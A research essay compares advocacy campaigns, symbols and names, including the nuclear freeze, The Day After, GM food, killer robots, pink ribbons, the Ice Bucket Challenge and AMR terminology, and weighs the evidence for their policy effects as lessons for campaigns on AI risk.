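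Advocates also changed how Congress compared diseases. AIDS received so much more research money than other diseases that advocates for those diseases could divide funding by deaths and show that their own patients were getting less. According to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding*, legislators liked this apparently simple measure, and advocates encouraged them to see patients, rather than scientists or the general public, as the beneficiaries of research.

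Once people saw research funding as help for particular patients, it mattered more whether those patients seemed to deserve it. Lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, got smaller funding increases than their death rates and advocacy predicted. Diseases that mainly affect women or Black Americans also fared worse, although breast cancer was an exception. Best noted that pancreatic cancer was also at a disadvantage because it often kills patients before they have time to tell their stories.

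Best argues in her 2019 book that successful campaigns mostly don't take money from other diseases, and that the NIH budget would have been smaller without the campaigns. In an earlier article, she found that advocacy shifted the distribution of funding away from disadvantaged groups. Both can be true if the total grows fast enough, and the NIH budget did grow rapidly in the years she studied. She was unsure what would happen once it leveled off.

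### Conditions that recur

The table compares the cases on five conditions that seem to have helped. It includes the yearly Earth Day as the case without a clear policy result.

| Case | Drafted demand | Lasting organization | Identifiable victims | Available remedy | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day 1970 | Yes, from officials | Yes, much of it new | People in smoggy cities | Partly | Carmakers, with few allies in Congress |
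| AIDS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Care, and drugs in trials | Divided on drug rules, weak on the CARE Act |
| Breast cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | More research | Very little |
| Ozone | Yes, from governments | Yes | Hardly any | Substitutes in development | Divided |
| Yearly Earth Day | Changes from year to year | Yes | Varies | Varies | Often strong |

A written policy proposal best distinguishes the successful campaigns from the annual Earth Days. The campaigners didn't always write it. At the first Earth Day, in 1970, the crowds asked for dozens of things, while officials and senators had a standards bill and a plan for an agency. Much as in Kingdon's account of a policy window, a vague campaign can succeed if somebody in government has a proposal ready. Organizers who can't count on that would do better to write their own, as ACT UP and the breast cancer coalition did.

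Lasting organization seems necessary but is clearly not enough to change policy, since the yearly Earth Day has had it for decades. Organization matters most after a law passes. Regulators later extended the deadlines in the Clean Air Act, and Rogers complained that enforcement had been weak ever since. In 1984, 14 years after the crowds of 1970, an environmental group was still active and sued the EPA over CFCs.

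Identifiable victims helped the AIDS and breast cancer campaigns, and Best's results suggest that sympathetic victims help more. The ozone case is encouraging for people who campaign on future harms, including those from advanced AI, because governments acted on a forecast of skin cancers, most of which had not happened yet. But governments also had measurements of the damage to the ozone layer and a fairly cheap remedy, since companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. A company that stops developing a more powerful AI system has no comparable substitute to sell.

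Weak opposition is probably the condition campaigners can do least about. According to Best, the big disease campaigns sought consensus and avoided challenging corporate interests, which is easier when campaigners are asking for research money. The Clean Air Act shows that Congress will sometimes impose costs on a powerful industry, but passing it took the failure of an earlier law and two presidential hopefuls competing for credit, as well as 20 million people at Earth Day events.

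## Case histories of campaigns against risky technologies

Campaigners against other risky technologies have often lacked the measurements of damage and the ready substitutes that helped governments restrict CFCs. Opponents of nuclear weapons feared a war that had not happened, opponents of genetically modified (GM) food feared harms that scientists had not found, and opponents of autonomous weapons began campaigning before armies had used them much. Each campaign had a memorable name or image, but their results differed greatly.

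### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight and reached its safest setting, 17 minutes, in 1991, according to Meyer's *How to Save the World*. On January 27, 2026, the magazine moved it forward four seconds to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been.

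A board of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies sets the Doomsday Clock each year, after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. The board uses its judgment rather than a formula. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists reasons for the setting, including growing nuclear arsenals, climate policy, military AI and "mirror life", synthetic bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that might evade normal biological controls. It also includes demands, such as new arms talks between the United States and Russia.

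The clock is famous, but no study seems to isolate its effect on opinion or policy. Comparing its settings with later policy would be misleading, because the board moves the hands in response to policy. For example, the 1991 setting followed the end of the Cold War and a treaty to cut long-range weapons. An evaluator could compare news coverage and searches on the day of the January announcement with a forecast, as Ayers and colleagues did for the Smokeout, but that would measure only attention. In its 2026 statement, the board complained that the major powers had become more aggressive instead of heeding the previous year's warning. Legislators also can't tell from a four-second move which danger got worse.

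### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because both sides would stop and could check on each other, opponents could not easily dismiss the plan as one-sided disarmament. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, describes how local activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts that year. It won 59% of the vote in places that also voted for Ronald Reagan. Campaigners later got it onto the ballot in ten states and the District of Columbia, and it lost only in Arizona.

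According to WNYC (2015), as many as a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Organizers had timed the rally for a United Nations special session on disarmament.

Congress gave the movement less than it wanted. Just before the rally, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected a freeze and endorsed Reagan's plan for arms cuts, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reported. Its House counterpart backed a freeze by 26 votes to 9, but in August the full House chose a Reagan-backed alternative by 204 to 202. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* reports that an alarmed White House contacted virtually every wavering member in the final days.

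The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Both sides claimed victory after more than 40 hours of debate, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that Reagan's supporters had amended the resolution so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set aside a similar measure. Even Cortright, who led a peace group at the time and thinks the movement achieved a great deal, concludes that the House resolution did nothing to restrain the nuclear buildup.

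The rally doesn't account for all of the change in the House. Democrats had gained more than 20 seats in the November 1982 elections, during a recession, and the amendments made the resolution easier to support. Organizers had also lost control of their demand. They had planned to spend several years building local support before asking Congress for anything, but sympathetic members introduced resolutions sooner, and the organizers felt they had to go along.

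There is better evidence that the movement influenced the White House. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* draws on interviews with officials from the time. Robert McFarlane, a national security adviser, recalled that the administration saw the freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. He told officials from the relevant agencies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. In April 1982, Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", although some officials in his administration had talked about winning one.

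Some weapons policy changed too. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that the administration wanted, and McFarlane said that getting money for weapons required a credible arms control policy. Huge protests worried allied governments in Western Europe, where the United States planned to deploy new missiles in late 1983. In November 1981, partly for public relations, Reagan had offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. One former arms control official told Wittner that the administration made the offer so that talks would fail, though others denied it. In 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on these missiles separately from other disputes. The administration could hardly reject its own proposal, and the two countries signed a treaty that December.

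Meyer warns that interviews and memoirs are poor evidence of a movement's influence because officials prefer to take the credit themselves. Their statements are therefore more persuasive when they do mention protesters, but Wittner's witnesses mostly describe managing public opinion, and the European protests may have mattered more to them than the American freeze campaign. Knopf's statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on long-range weapons during the Cold War.

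The main rival explanation is that Reagan wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons anyway. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes minutes from December 1984 that give his goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Peterson (2018), reviewing *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War*, notes that this goal might explain why antinuclear activism got as far as it did. Both explanations could be right, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons would have found it easier to overrule his advisers when voters and allies were demanding talks. He also needed a willing partner, and the talks achieved little until Gorbachev took power in 1985.

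Partial success made it harder to sustain protests. Meyer argues that protest falls when governments seem to be managing the problem, and disagrees with Downs that the public simply tires of an issue. Meyer's argument resembles Wlezien's thermostat model. Protest can therefore fall while the problem remains. After a 1963 treaty ended most atmospheric nuclear testing, the number of tests increased because countries could still test underground.

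### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. In *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) describes how nuclear freeze groups got advance copies, organized viewing parties and wrote discussion guides. One activist said ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives expected hysteria, and volunteers set up hotlines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

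Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the nuclear war film *The Day After* was shown and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, but they felt less able to help prevent it and had less wish to survive it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take antinuclear action, especially if they had watched the film.

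Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. The publicity probably affected them too, so the study had no group unaffected by the campaign. Other news may also have contributed, such as Soviet negotiators walking out of the talks on European missiles three days after the broadcast.

Dozens of other researchers also studied the film. Fiske (1986) reviewed their work in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and found that the film made nuclear war more salient, but only for several weeks. The studies repeatedly found no change in people's views on arms control or defense spending. One reason may be that about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left few people to convert. Some viewers called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

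Fiske's review found that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense that they could make a difference, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak's paper found that it weakened that sense. The disagreement matters because Fiske also found that antinuclear activists stood out for thinking often about nuclear war and believing that citizens could help prevent it. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film made people think more about nuclear war but feel less able to prevent it, a combination that researchers who study frightening messages also warn about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, describes the film as having successfully affected opinion and policy, but the audience studies support little more than a brief rise in how much people thought about nuclear war.

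Reagan watched the film at Camp David on October 10, 1983, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry, which Gizmodo reproduces, he concluded that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent", which was already his policy. He went ahead with the missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy, although Salon (2017) credits the film with turning him from a warmonger into a diplomat.

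The dates also suggest that the film did not change Reagan's mind. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* dates his line about nuclear war to a speech in Japan in November 1983, after he had seen the film, but Wittner traces it to a radio address 19 months earlier. Jack Matlock, who wrote Reagan's notably conciliatory speech of January 1984, recalled that the officials who recruited him some months before the speech had told him the president had decided to negotiate. The film may have strengthened Reagan's feelings, but he already held the views that its admirers say it gave him.

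### Genetically modified food

Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*. The word suggested a monster made by reckless scientists and was easy to put on a placard. British newspapers began using "Frankenstein food" in the late 1990s, with the heaviest coverage in February 1999.

Shoppers had at first been willing to buy GM food. In early 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap, clearly labeled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. That March, after years of saying that beef was safe, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). In the autumn, the first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe mixed with ordinary ones. Much processed food contains soy, so shoppers could no longer tell which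 products contained GM ingredients.

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998. The next year, five member states said they would block further approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing, and the unofficial moratorium lasted until 2004. Under the rules that replaced it, sellers must label food made from GM crops even if no modified DNA remains in it, as with refined oil. They don't have to label accidental traces of up to 0.9%, or meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed.

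People have offered at least four explanations for this outcome. The weakest is probably the label "Frankenfood". The word was American, yet American critics of genetic engineering campaigned for about 20 years with few followers, little money and no major lasting victories. The name may have made the British panic worse, but a good name was clearly not enough to make a campaign succeed.

BSE gave Europeans a recent reason to distrust officials who told them that food was safe. That explanation fits the timing in Britain, although the tomato purée kept selling for some time after the government's admission. It fits Austria less well, because more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997, four years before the country found its first case of BSE. Austrians could have learned distrust from British news, but they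 had other reasons to object, such as a strong organic farming sector.

Trade interests may have made the moratorium easier to keep. American farmers grew most of the new crops, so European farmers lost little when imports fell. But European companies such as Zeneca and Novartis had invested heavily in the technology and wanted approvals. Europe also kept importing large amounts of GM soy, which its farmers needed for animal feed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals unduly but did not decide whether GM food was safe.

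Supermarkets' decisions best explain why the products disappeared. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own brands in 1998, and larger competitors followed in 1999. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers almost nothing, so a supermarket could avoid an argument with its customers by changing suppliers. Campaigners supplied much of the pressure, but they needed to persuade only a few companies that depended on their reputations. The meat and milk exemption fits this explanation, since shoppers were less likely to notice what a cow had eaten.

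Critics object that the campaign did harm by moving policy away from the evidence. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. That year more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to stop opposing GM crops, especially "golden rice", which scientists had designed to reduce vitamin A deficiency in poor countries.

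Campaigners answer that a lack of proven harm doesn't establish long-term safety, that people are entitled to know how their food was made, and that they also objected to herbicide use and seed patents. They have a point about farming. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM sugar beet and oilseed rape than in conventional ones, because of how farmers used herbicides on the GM crops, although the result was reversed for maize. The case against eating GM food is much weaker, yet a word like "Frankenfood" draws attention to it. A label on refined oil can inform a shopper who dislikes the seed industry, but it is hard to defend as a safety measure.

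### Killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In April 2013, a group of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, with a mock killer robot for photographers. They wanted a treaty banning such weapons before they came into wide use. Several of the organizers had worked on the 1997 treaty against landmines. That campaign could show journalists people who had lost limbs, whereas the new one relied on an imagined future. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, showed swarms of tiny drones killing students.

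The campaign reached the international agenda quickly. By November 2013, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful arms, had agreed to discuss the subject. Its name probably helped the campaign get news coverage, but it annoyed some diplomats and engineers, who thought it suggested humanoid movie robots when the real systems were more likely to be drones and missiles.

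Two survey experiments tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was and whether films explained it. An earlier poll had found that 55% of Americans opposed such weapons, and campaigns used results like this to argue that the public was on their side. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave respondents different scenarios. People became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. A government that wants the weapons will certainly mention an enemy, which respondents to a general question may not have considered.

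In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or these viewers may have differed from other people in some other way. Young and Carpenter also randomly chose some respondents to answer questions about science fiction before giving their views on the weapons. These questions strengthened opposition among heavy viewers but had little effect on people in general. A campaign that refers to *The Terminator* may therefore mostly energize people who already know and fear the story.

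After more than a decade of talks, no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force as of December 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In 2025, 42 countries said a draft text was good enough to start negotiations. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate others. That November, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 in support of work toward an agreement, with the United States and Russia opposed. The mandate of the expert group holding the talks ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any treaty that countries negotiate would still need ratification.

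### What separated the campaigns

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has proposed comparing past movements that opposed nuclear technology, GM crops and other biotechnology, alongside a trial of messages about AI. In its funding request on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, the group says it would use qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that go with success. It promises at least three historical cases, which is very few, because even four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways. The comparison below also has too few cases and is best treated as a source of hypotheses.

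| | Nuclear weapons | GM food | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered harm | Hiroshima, wartime bombing | None from GM food, but BSE | Little at the launch |
| Visible product | Missiles near people's homes | Food on the shelf | Hardly any at first |
| Consumer choice | None | Yes | None |
| State interest in the technology | Very strong | Moderate and divided | Strong |
| Result | Fewer weapons, no freeze | Moratorium and labels | Talks, no treaty |

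Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After* worked because many people in 1983 remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Memory may well help, but the campaign against GM food won without a GM disaster. *Go Mobilize*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers GM food a relevant precedent for AI partly for this reason. BSE shows that harm from a different technology can substitute for such a disaster if it involves the same regulators. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article in Waging Nonviolence by Social Change Lab's director, adds that disasters such as Chernobyl mostly amplify movements that already exist.

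State interest fits the results better. Governments were willing to restrict GM crops, which most of them could do without. Nuclear powers gave up some missiles but kept enough to deter an attack, and the leading military powers have refused to give up autonomous weapons before learning how useful the weapons will be. *Go Mobilize* acknowledges that GM crops had limited geopolitical importance, whereas people often describe AI as an arms race between the United States and China. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the same forum, compares AI to the railroads, which no major country could safely reject. The commenter thinks that a clear scientific consensus on the danger would influence policymakers more than public pressure would.

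Consumer choice gave GM campaigners a way around governments, but AI campaigners have only a weak version of it. Shoppers could avoid eating GM food by not buying it, whereas cancelling a chatbot subscription doesn't protect the subscriber from a dangerous system that someone else builds. The nearest equivalent to the supermarkets might be large business customers, who could refuse to buy from developers that don't meet certain safety standards. They would probably have to give up more than the supermarket chain Iceland did when it changed its soy supplier.

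## Whether symbols and names deepen support or trivialize a cause

Critics often say that ribbons, stunts and catchy names trivialize a serious cause. They may mean that people who wear a ribbon feel they have done their part, which researchers can test by asking the wearers for more help later. They may mean that companies use the symbol until it no longer stands for any demand. Or they may mean that a name or image makes a danger seem unserious, as some diplomats complained about "killer robots". A campaign could cause one of these harms without the others.

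### Whether a small act replaces a larger one

Psychologists have reasons to expect either result. People like to be consistent, so someone who has signed a petition may find it harder to refuse the next request. But a good deed can make people feel entitled to skip the next one, an effect called *moral licensing*.

The classic evidence for consistency is a 1966 study by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. A researcher asked Californian householders to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard on their lawns. About 76% of them agreed, compared with 17% of householders who had received no earlier request, though the groups were small.

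Critics call online token support "slacktivism". In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), the marketing researchers Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza proposed that the effect of a token depends on who sees it. Shortly before Remembrance Day, they gave some students at a Canadian university a poppy to wear in honor of veterans, gave others a poppy hidden in an envelope, and gave a third group nothing. Another researcher down the corridor then asked all of them to donate to veterans. Students with a hidden poppy donated 86 cents on average, compared with 34 cents for those wearing one and 15 cents for those given nothing.

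The researchers argued that wearing a visible poppy had already satisfied people's wish to look good, while wearing a hidden one made them think about their own values. They found a similar pattern with other tokens and requests. The difference depended partly on how connected people felt to the cause.

The students who wore poppies gave no less than those who had none, so these results don't show that wearing a ribbon makes people less generous. At worst, the poppy brought in no extra help. The safe driving sign was also visible, in a window or on a car, and it seems to have made householders much more helpful, perhaps because they had to agree to live with it, whereas a student could take off a poppy a minute later.

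Later experiments produced equally mixed results. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013) found that people who signed an online petition about gun control were more likely to donate to a related charity, although the signers had chosen to sign and may have cared more to begin with. Gert Cornelissen found that people who could click a box to support UNICEF later thought of fewer slogans for it, but were no more or less likely to buy a chocolate bar that it sold. Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein (2015) measured something closer to mobilization, and found that a low-effort online action made people less willing to attend a panel discussion or a demonstration, apparently because they felt they had already helped their group.

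Pooling the studies doesn't settle the matter. A 2015 review of 91 experiments on moral licensing found a modest effect (0.31 standard deviations). When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for journals' preference for positive results, their two estimates were 0.18 and slightly below zero. Also, most of the experiments measured what people did within the hour, while campaigners need to know what people will do next year.

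### What viral campaigns left behind

Records from Facebook cover longer periods and far more people. Kevin Lewis and colleagues studied 1.2 million members of the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group that opposed mass killing in western Sudan. Only 0.24% of members gave money through it. Governance Across Borders' *Online Slacktivism* (2014) compares this with mailed appeals, which typically get donations from 2% to 8% of recipients, and adds that activity in the group declined quickly.

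The comparison is a little unfair, because charities mail people who seem likely to give, while anyone could join the group with a click. The 0.24% of its 1.2 million members who donated still came to nearly 3,000 people, as many donors as a charity would get by mailing between 36,000 and 144,000 people. But an organizer who judged the size of the movement by the group's membership would have greatly overestimated it. In a separate field experiment on Facebook, Nicola Lacetera and colleagues reached 6.4 million users with charity campaigns and got 30 donations.

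The Ice Bucket Challenge did far better. In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads, then dared friends to do the same or give money to fight amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The ALS Association, an American charity, received about $100 million in a month, up from $2.8 million in the same month of 2013. It raised $115 million over the summer and assigned $77 million of that to research.

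Some of the research produced results. In 2016, scientists who had received some of the money linked a gene called NEK1 to the disease. The association also put $2.2 million into developing a drug that American regulators approved in 2022. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial found no benefit. Drugs often fail in larger trials, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against the campaign.

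A repeat in August 2015 raised only around $1 million. Yearly donations then settled about a quarter above their old level, according to the association, so most 2014 donors did not become regular ones. A single gift can still pay for years of research, but a campaign for a law usually needs people who keep pressing for it.

Federal policy on ALS changed long after the Ice Bucket Challenge. In December 2021, Congress authorized $100 million a year for five years for research and for access to experimental treatments. I AM ALS, a patient group founded in 2019, led much of the lobbying. The challenge may have made its work easier, since legislators had already heard of the disease, but nobody seems to have measured this.

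*Kony 2012* had a similar reach and a much harder goal. The charity Invisible Children released the half-hour film in March 2012 to make Joseph Kony famous. His armed group, the Lord's Resistance Army, had abducted tens of thousands of children in central Africa. The film got about 100 million views in six days. It asked viewers to cover their cities with posters on the night of April 20. In Vancouver, about 21,000 people signed up for the event on Facebook and 17 came, according to local news reports.

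The campaign had some influence in Washington. Senators introduced a resolution condemning Kony within weeks, and in April President Obama said he would keep about 100 military advisers in the region to help find him. But Obama had sent the advisers in October 2011 under a 2010 law, so the main American policy came before the film. In the winter before that law passed, Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma blocked the bill over its cost. Supporters camped outside his office for 11 days until he agreed to a compromise. They had a clearer effect on policy than the film did, though they were a tiny group compared with its audience.

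The United States withdrew its advisers in 2017 without catching Kony. Kony 2012 and the Ice Bucket Challenge both drew enormous attention, but the ALS Association could use a $20 donation immediately. Invisible Children needed governments to find one man in a very large forest, and supporters' posters did little to help with that.

### The pink ribbon as a brand

The pink ribbon is the usual example of a symbol that lost its political meaning through marketing. In her 2006 book *Pink Ribbons, Inc.*, Samantha King, a scholar of health and culture, argued that companies found breast cancer an ideal cause because it affected their main customers, offended nobody, and could be presented as a story of cheerful survivors. In her account, shopping took the place of harder questions about what causes the disease and who gets good treatment.

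Breast Cancer Action, an activist group in San Francisco, popularized the word "pinkwashing" for companies that promote the ribbon while selling products that may contribute to the disease. In a much-mocked example from 2010, KFC sold fried chicken in pink buckets and gave 50 cents per bucket to the Susan G. Komen foundation.

The foundation's defenders can point to the money raised, including more than $4 million from the chicken promotion alone. Evelyn Lauder, the cosmetics executive who helped launch the ribbon, also founded a research charity in 1993 that has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Women who had once hidden the disease could talk about it more easily. Although the ribbon lost its political demand, the breast cancer coalition did not need a political ribbon to win its federal research money.

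Ribbon products may replace some other giving rather than add to it, which would weaken the case of King's critics. In two laboratory studies published in 2011, Aradhna Krishna found that people gave less to charity directly after buying a product linked to a cause, and that the total going to the cause could fall. This is the best evidence that commercial use does harm, but the studies measured donations, not whether buyers of pink products also become less likely to write to Congress.

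The ribbon's fame also gave critics leverage over companies, because a company that advertises its concern about a disease is easier to embarrass over it. Yoplait donated to Komen for each pink yogurt lid that customers returned, but some of its milk came from cows treated with a growth hormone. Breast Cancer Action campaigned against the company, and in 2009 Yoplait's owner promised to stop using the milk, although the link between the hormone and cancer was unproven.

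The color pink may have made the risk seem smaller to some women. Stefano Puntoni and colleagues reported in 2011 that reminders of being a woman, including pink designs, led women to rate their own risk of breast cancer lower and to remember advertisements about it less well. They thought the women were defending themselves against an unpleasant thought. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on protest props, such as the giant heads at the December march in London.

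### A slow danger with a poor name

Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria and other microbes become able to survive the drugs used against them. It was linked to an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019, but there is no single outbreak to film, and the public knows most of the infections by other names. Campaigners have long blamed the term itself for part of the public's indifference.

In *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions and be remembered*, Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested six names for antimicrobial resistance alongside 34 other health terms. They asked 237 Americans and 924 Britons to rate how risky each term sounded, from 1 to 7, and later to pick out the terms they had seen from a longer list. The table gives the British results.

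| Name | Average risk rating | Share who remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.88 | 82% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5.69 | 91% |
| Superbugs | 5.60 | 88% |
| Bacterial resistance | 5.14 | 89% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.93 | 83% |
| AMR | 4.13 | 81% |

"Cancer" scored 6.65 for perceived risk, while "AMR" (antimicrobial resistance) scored about as low as "chicken pox" and "diarrhea". Ratings for "AMR" also varied much less than those for the other names, which suggests that many people chose the middle of the scale because they didn't know what it meant. The names differed fairly little in how well people remembered them. Familiar names tended to sound riskier, so some of the gap in perceived risk might close if officials used one name consistently for years.

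Wellcome, a British health research foundation, had already looked for a better name. For Wellcome's *Reframing Resistance* (2019), researchers surveyed 12,169 people in seven countries and held 18 focus groups. No name was clearly the best. Many participants thought that a patient's body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant, and concluded that people who seldom take antibiotics have nothing to worry about. Wellcome therefore recommended "drug-resistant infections" and advised against using "antibiotic resistance" alone.

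A later experiment favored "antibiotic resistance", the name Wellcome had advised against. Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension and subsequent behavioural intent*, showed 4,296 British adults the same poster under one of four titles. On average, people who saw "Antimicrobial Resistance - AMR" agreed with 81.0% of five statements about the problem, such as that it was urgent or that they understood it. Those who saw "Antibiotic Resistance" agreed with 86.3%. Among the 594 people who had not known of the problem before, the figures were 59.2% and 76.6%. People remembered "Superbugs", a favorite of British newspapers, worst.

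The experiment left out "drug-resistant infections" because members of the public who helped to design it didn't like the phrase, so it doesn't show which of the two recommendations is better. Its results do suggest that a name may change behavior very little. Whichever title they had read, 8% to 9% of people said they would ask for antibiotics for a cough and sore throat. The abstract reports that two names made people less likely to stop a course of antibiotics early, but only 376 people answered that question. The difference was not statistically significant for "Antibiotic Resistance" and was borderline for "The Antibiotic Crisis".

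An evocative phrase can also backfire. Health agencies often call antimicrobial resistance a "silent pandemic". *Should we stop referring to the pandemic of antimicrobial resistance as silent?* (Sirota, 2024) compared this phrase with plain "pandemic" in three experiments on 1,677 Britons. The word "silent" made no measurable difference in the first two. In the third, people who read that the pandemic was silent because it spread gradually and got less attention than it deserved saw less of a threat (by 0.27 standard deviations) and were less willing to support action (by 0.35). Campaigners who complain that a threat is being ignored may therefore make people less concerned about it.

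Campaigners can do more with a whole message than with a name. In *Framing superbugs*, Metcalfe, Aldalooj and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,934 people to read either a text based on United Nations material or one of four texts that followed Wellcome's advice. That advice includes describing the problem as a threat to modern medicine, with examples such as routine surgery, and asking for a specific action. People who read the texts that followed Wellcome's advice were more likely to donate money or sign a petition.

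### "Climate change" or "climate crisis"

Climate campaigners have argued about names for longer. Young (2025), writing for the British Psychological Society, recalls that an adviser to President George W. Bush preferred "climate change" to "global warming" in 2002 because it sounded less frightening. In 2019 the *Guardian* newspaper told its writers to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" because it considered "climate change" too passive and gentle.

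*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024), by Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, is the largest test of these terms. It covers two experiments on a total of 6,132 people, one across 63 countries and a replication in the United States. The choice of term had no effect on people's willingness to act, and Young reports that it had none on concern or support for policy either. Grist describes an earlier experiment which found that "crisis" and "emergency" did not change readers' emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help.

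Some studies suggest that the stronger terms do slightly worse. When researchers randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms, "climate change" and "global warming" caused the most concern and "climate justice" the least, with "crisis" and "emergency" in between. NAAEE's *Investigating the Best Term for Global Warming* summarizes an exploratory study in which "climate crisis" was the term most likely to provoke disbelief. Familiarity may explain part of this, as it did with the names for drug resistance.

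Older American studies did find differences. In an experiment on 2,267 people published in 2011, Republicans were 16 percentage points more likely to say that "climate change" was real than that "global warming" was, while the wording made little difference to other respondents. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs. Climate Change* (2014) reported that "global warming" drew more support for personal and national action. These findings can both be true, because a term might put off doubters while engaging people who already believe. The effects may also have faded as Americans heard both terms for another decade and settled into party positions. In the five-term study, 91% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "climate change", according to the USC Price School, a much larger gap than any change of wording produced in these experiments.

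Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) accepts that the words may not inspire anyone to act, but argues that they matter anyway. An accurate name can be worth using for its own sake, but a campaign shouldn't rely on it to get a law passed.

### From better words to government action

Nearly all of this research measures what individuals give, remember, feel or intend. A few of the naming experiments asked about policy. Sirota, for example, asked whether the government should spend more on antimicrobial resistance and whether people would support strict rules on drug use, but averaged the answers with people's intentions for their own behavior. None of the experiments tested whether a symbol or a name affected a vote or a budget.

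Wellcome's case for better language depends on that missing step. CIDRAP's *Experts urge better antimicrobial resistance messaging*, a news report on the study, reports the argument that governments had taken few concrete steps partly because the public was not pressing them, which was partly because experts had explained the danger badly. This is plausible, but governments put the problem on their agenda under its worst-scoring names. World leaders adopted declarations on "antimicrobial resistance" at the United Nations in 2016 and 2024, and the second set a target of cutting deaths by 10% by 2030. Officials and scientists already understood the term. In 2023 the World Health Organization renamed its yearly observance World AMR Awareness Week, using the abbreviation that scored lowest with the British public.

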